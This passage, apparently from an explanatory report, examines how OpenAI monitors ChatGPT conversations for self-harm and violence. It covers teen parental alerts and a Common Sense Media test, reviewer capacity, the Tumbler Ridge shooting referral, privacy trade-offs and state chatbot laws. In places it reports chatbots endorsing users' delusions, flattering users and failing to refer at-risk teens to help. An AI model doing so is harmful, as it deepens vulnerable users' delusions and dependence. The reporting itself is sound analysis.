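The choice of model can matter a great deal. On the same excerpts from real delusional chats, GPT-5.4 endorsed the delusion far less often than GPT-4o, though extra reasoning made little difference. A new model brought into a conversation also receives the earlier messages, and any agreement in them can influence its replies. Gemini was largely free of that influence when it assessed Brooks's theory.

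### Alerting a parent or a friend

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the chats, and OpenAI tells them only what they need to know to help keep the teenager safe.

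In April 2026, OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact to receive alerts. Because users choose the contact, this is less intrusive than an alert they never agreed to. But they have to set it up before they need it, and someone hiding her thoughts from everyone may not name a contact.

#### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, tested the parental alerts in 2026. In August of that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the launch.

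ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have.

Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in some cases for up to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

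OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI's explanation and the institute's both fit the results, because the accounts with weeks of history had also had time to link. Testers could settle the question by linking new accounts, waiting two days and then sending one explicit statement of a suicide plan.

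If the institute is right, OpenAI has used accumulated risk where it is least suitable, because one clear statement of a plan should be enough to trigger an alert. Waiting for more evidence would spare parents some false alarms but would miss a teenager who mentions a plan only once.

OpenAI and the institute also disagree about referrals. OpenAI says its larger-scale data show that users under 18 saw more hotline information during the test period. That doesn't contradict the institute's finding, since ChatGPT could show the information more often and still not show it to many of the teenagers who need it.

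Some teenagers may never get these protections. Testers who had registered as adults told ChatGPT that they were 13, but it didn't switch them to the teen version over many days. OpenAI replied that it deliberately uses several signals, and that an age prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protections, though weaker ones.

A safeguard for learning was also easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Teenagers can leave the mode by deleting a prefix, or they can choose "Show me the answer". OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally lets teenagers leave the mode, because it designed Study Hours to be flexible rather than a parental lock.

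Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has full editorial independence, and its verdict of "unacceptable risk" goes against OpenAI's interests.

### The people who read flagged chats

Human reviewers can clear the novelist and the crisis-line volunteer, but there are too many alarms for people to read them all. At five minutes each, reviewing the million or so alarms from the single detector would take about 15,000 people reading six hours a day. With the better second check, it would take about 1,600.

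OpenAI's team is apparently much smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One worker, Sarah, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team in early 2025 searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even if OpenAI's systems scored Raine's messages that spring, the scores would probably not have reached an investigator.

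By August 2025, when users seemed to be planning to harm others, OpenAI was sending their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI said that reviewers also consider any pattern over time and can pass a case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases there are, how many are false alarms or how long a review takes, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works.

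OpenAI pays many contractors to read users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information, to help improve its models. Cox (2026) revealed the project from leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, and Constantin (2026) covers it in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Since OpenAI pays for this work, it could presumably afford a larger safety team.

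### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A warning can also reach people who decide not to pass it on. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school. The case shows what can happen between detection and referral, although as far as anyone knows it did not involve cooperative use.

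OpenAI identified the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, writes that automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, and banned the account instead.

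*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a statement carried by MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

Van Rootselaar had a second account, so the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). A monitor that keeps a separate total for each account would not have connected the new chats with the old ones. OpenAI now says it tries to ban a banned user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones.

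The June decision is hard to judge without the chats. In September 2026, Mother Jones magazine published what it says were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which raised the question of whether the chatbot had coached her. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

#### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to Global News, she wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

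If OpenAI changed the rules before the shooting, it already had a record of an account that met the new criteria. Her wording suggests that the company applied them only to new cases, though the letter gives no exact date for the change. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP. Any company could review its old cases this way whenever it lowers its threshold.

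OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, according to The Logic. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols and was working on a report.

An earlier referral might not have prevented the attack, and a lower threshold for referral has drawbacks too. Suppose 1 in 500 people whose chats alarm a reviewer would go on to attack someone. If OpenAI referred them all to the police, 499 of every 500 referrals would be about people who would not attack anyone, including some who are ill or writing fiction. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a crisis, as the death of Alex Taylor shows.

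In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Under that policy, it would not have referred Raine's or Rottenberg's case, however clear the warning.

### The privacy objection

Detecting slow harms requires a company to read more of a user's messages and keep information for longer. Over six months, someone may tell a chatbot about an affair, an illness and a plan to leave their job. They wouldn't want a stranger to read any of this, but a false alarm over one joke could expose all of it.

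ChatGPT already stores some of this information as memories to personalise its answers. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a study in which the chatbot had created 96% of memories without users asking it to. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Letting ChatGPT remember personal details, such as a diet, does not amount to consent for the company's staff to assess the user's marriage.

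Many users did not expect this kind of scrutiny. Al-Sibai writes that people were "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats for threats and might contact the police. Geist argues that the right response to Tumbler Ridge is more transparency, not more reporting to the police.

#### Would people stop confiding?

Surveillance could also make people less safe if it stops them from telling chatbots about their distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist and best friend. If she had thought ChatGPT might alert someone, she might not have told it either.

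Suppose that 100 people confide suicidal thoughts in a chatbot, and its encouragement alone leads 10 of them to get help. Alerts would lead another 30 to get help if all 100 still confided, but some people would stop confiding once they knew about the alerts. If 25 still confided and 40% of them got help, 10 people would get help, the same number as without alerts. If fewer than 25 confided, the alerts would do more harm than good at that rate.

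The real figures are unknown, but OpenAI could study the effect by comparing how often teenagers mention self-harm in the weeks before and after a parent links their account, with unlinked teenagers as a comparison group. A fall among the linked teenagers would suggest they had become more guarded, though some families may link accounts because they are already worried.

#### Ways to read less

A company can limit monitoring to a few serious dangers, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. This is easier to justify than monitoring people's lives in general, but it leaves out delusion and dependence.

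Deleting records quickly reduces what a data leak or a court order can reveal. It works well for a crisis that lasts days, but the company loses the evidence of a change that takes months.

A company can also study conversations in aggregate, as OpenAI does with AI judges and Anthropic does with grouped summaries. It can learn, for example, that its model flatters people who ask about their relationships, and then change the model for everyone without identifying any of those users. Aggregate study cannot help the person in a particular conversation.

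The best approach therefore depends on the harm. A suicide plan calls for a response to one person, so someone has to know whose plan it is. Sycophancy comes from the chatbot, so fixing it mostly requires information about the chatbot. That makes aggregate analysis a good first choice for delusion and dependence, though it may not be enough for someone whose delusion or dependence is already severe.

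### What California and New York require

California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can do much of this, but their makers may dispute that the definitions cover these products.

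| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users at risk to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | For known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with a suggestion to take a break | For all users, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours of continuing use |
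| Reporting | Yearly reports to the state from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | No regular reports |
| Enforcement | People injured by a violation can sue | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. When companies know a user is a minor, they must take measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions.

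Neither law requires companies to count harmful messages, harmful conversations or outcomes for users. California's law requires them to report referrals, which measure how often the company responded. Raine's case could have added more than a hundred referrals to such a report without any sign that they had failed. A company could double its figure by showing the same banner twice as often. Outcomes matter mainly in lawsuits, which come after the harm.

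A company could meet the suicide requirements with an ordinary message filter connected to a helpline notice. The three-hour rules go beyond single messages, but they apply to continuing use. Someone who opens a new chat for forty minutes every evening could become dependent on a companion over a year without reaching the limit. Neither law requires a company to look for delusions, growing dependence or lost skills.

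State investigators may be able to get information that these laws don't require companies to report. In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from several states investigating the safety of its chatbot's users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).
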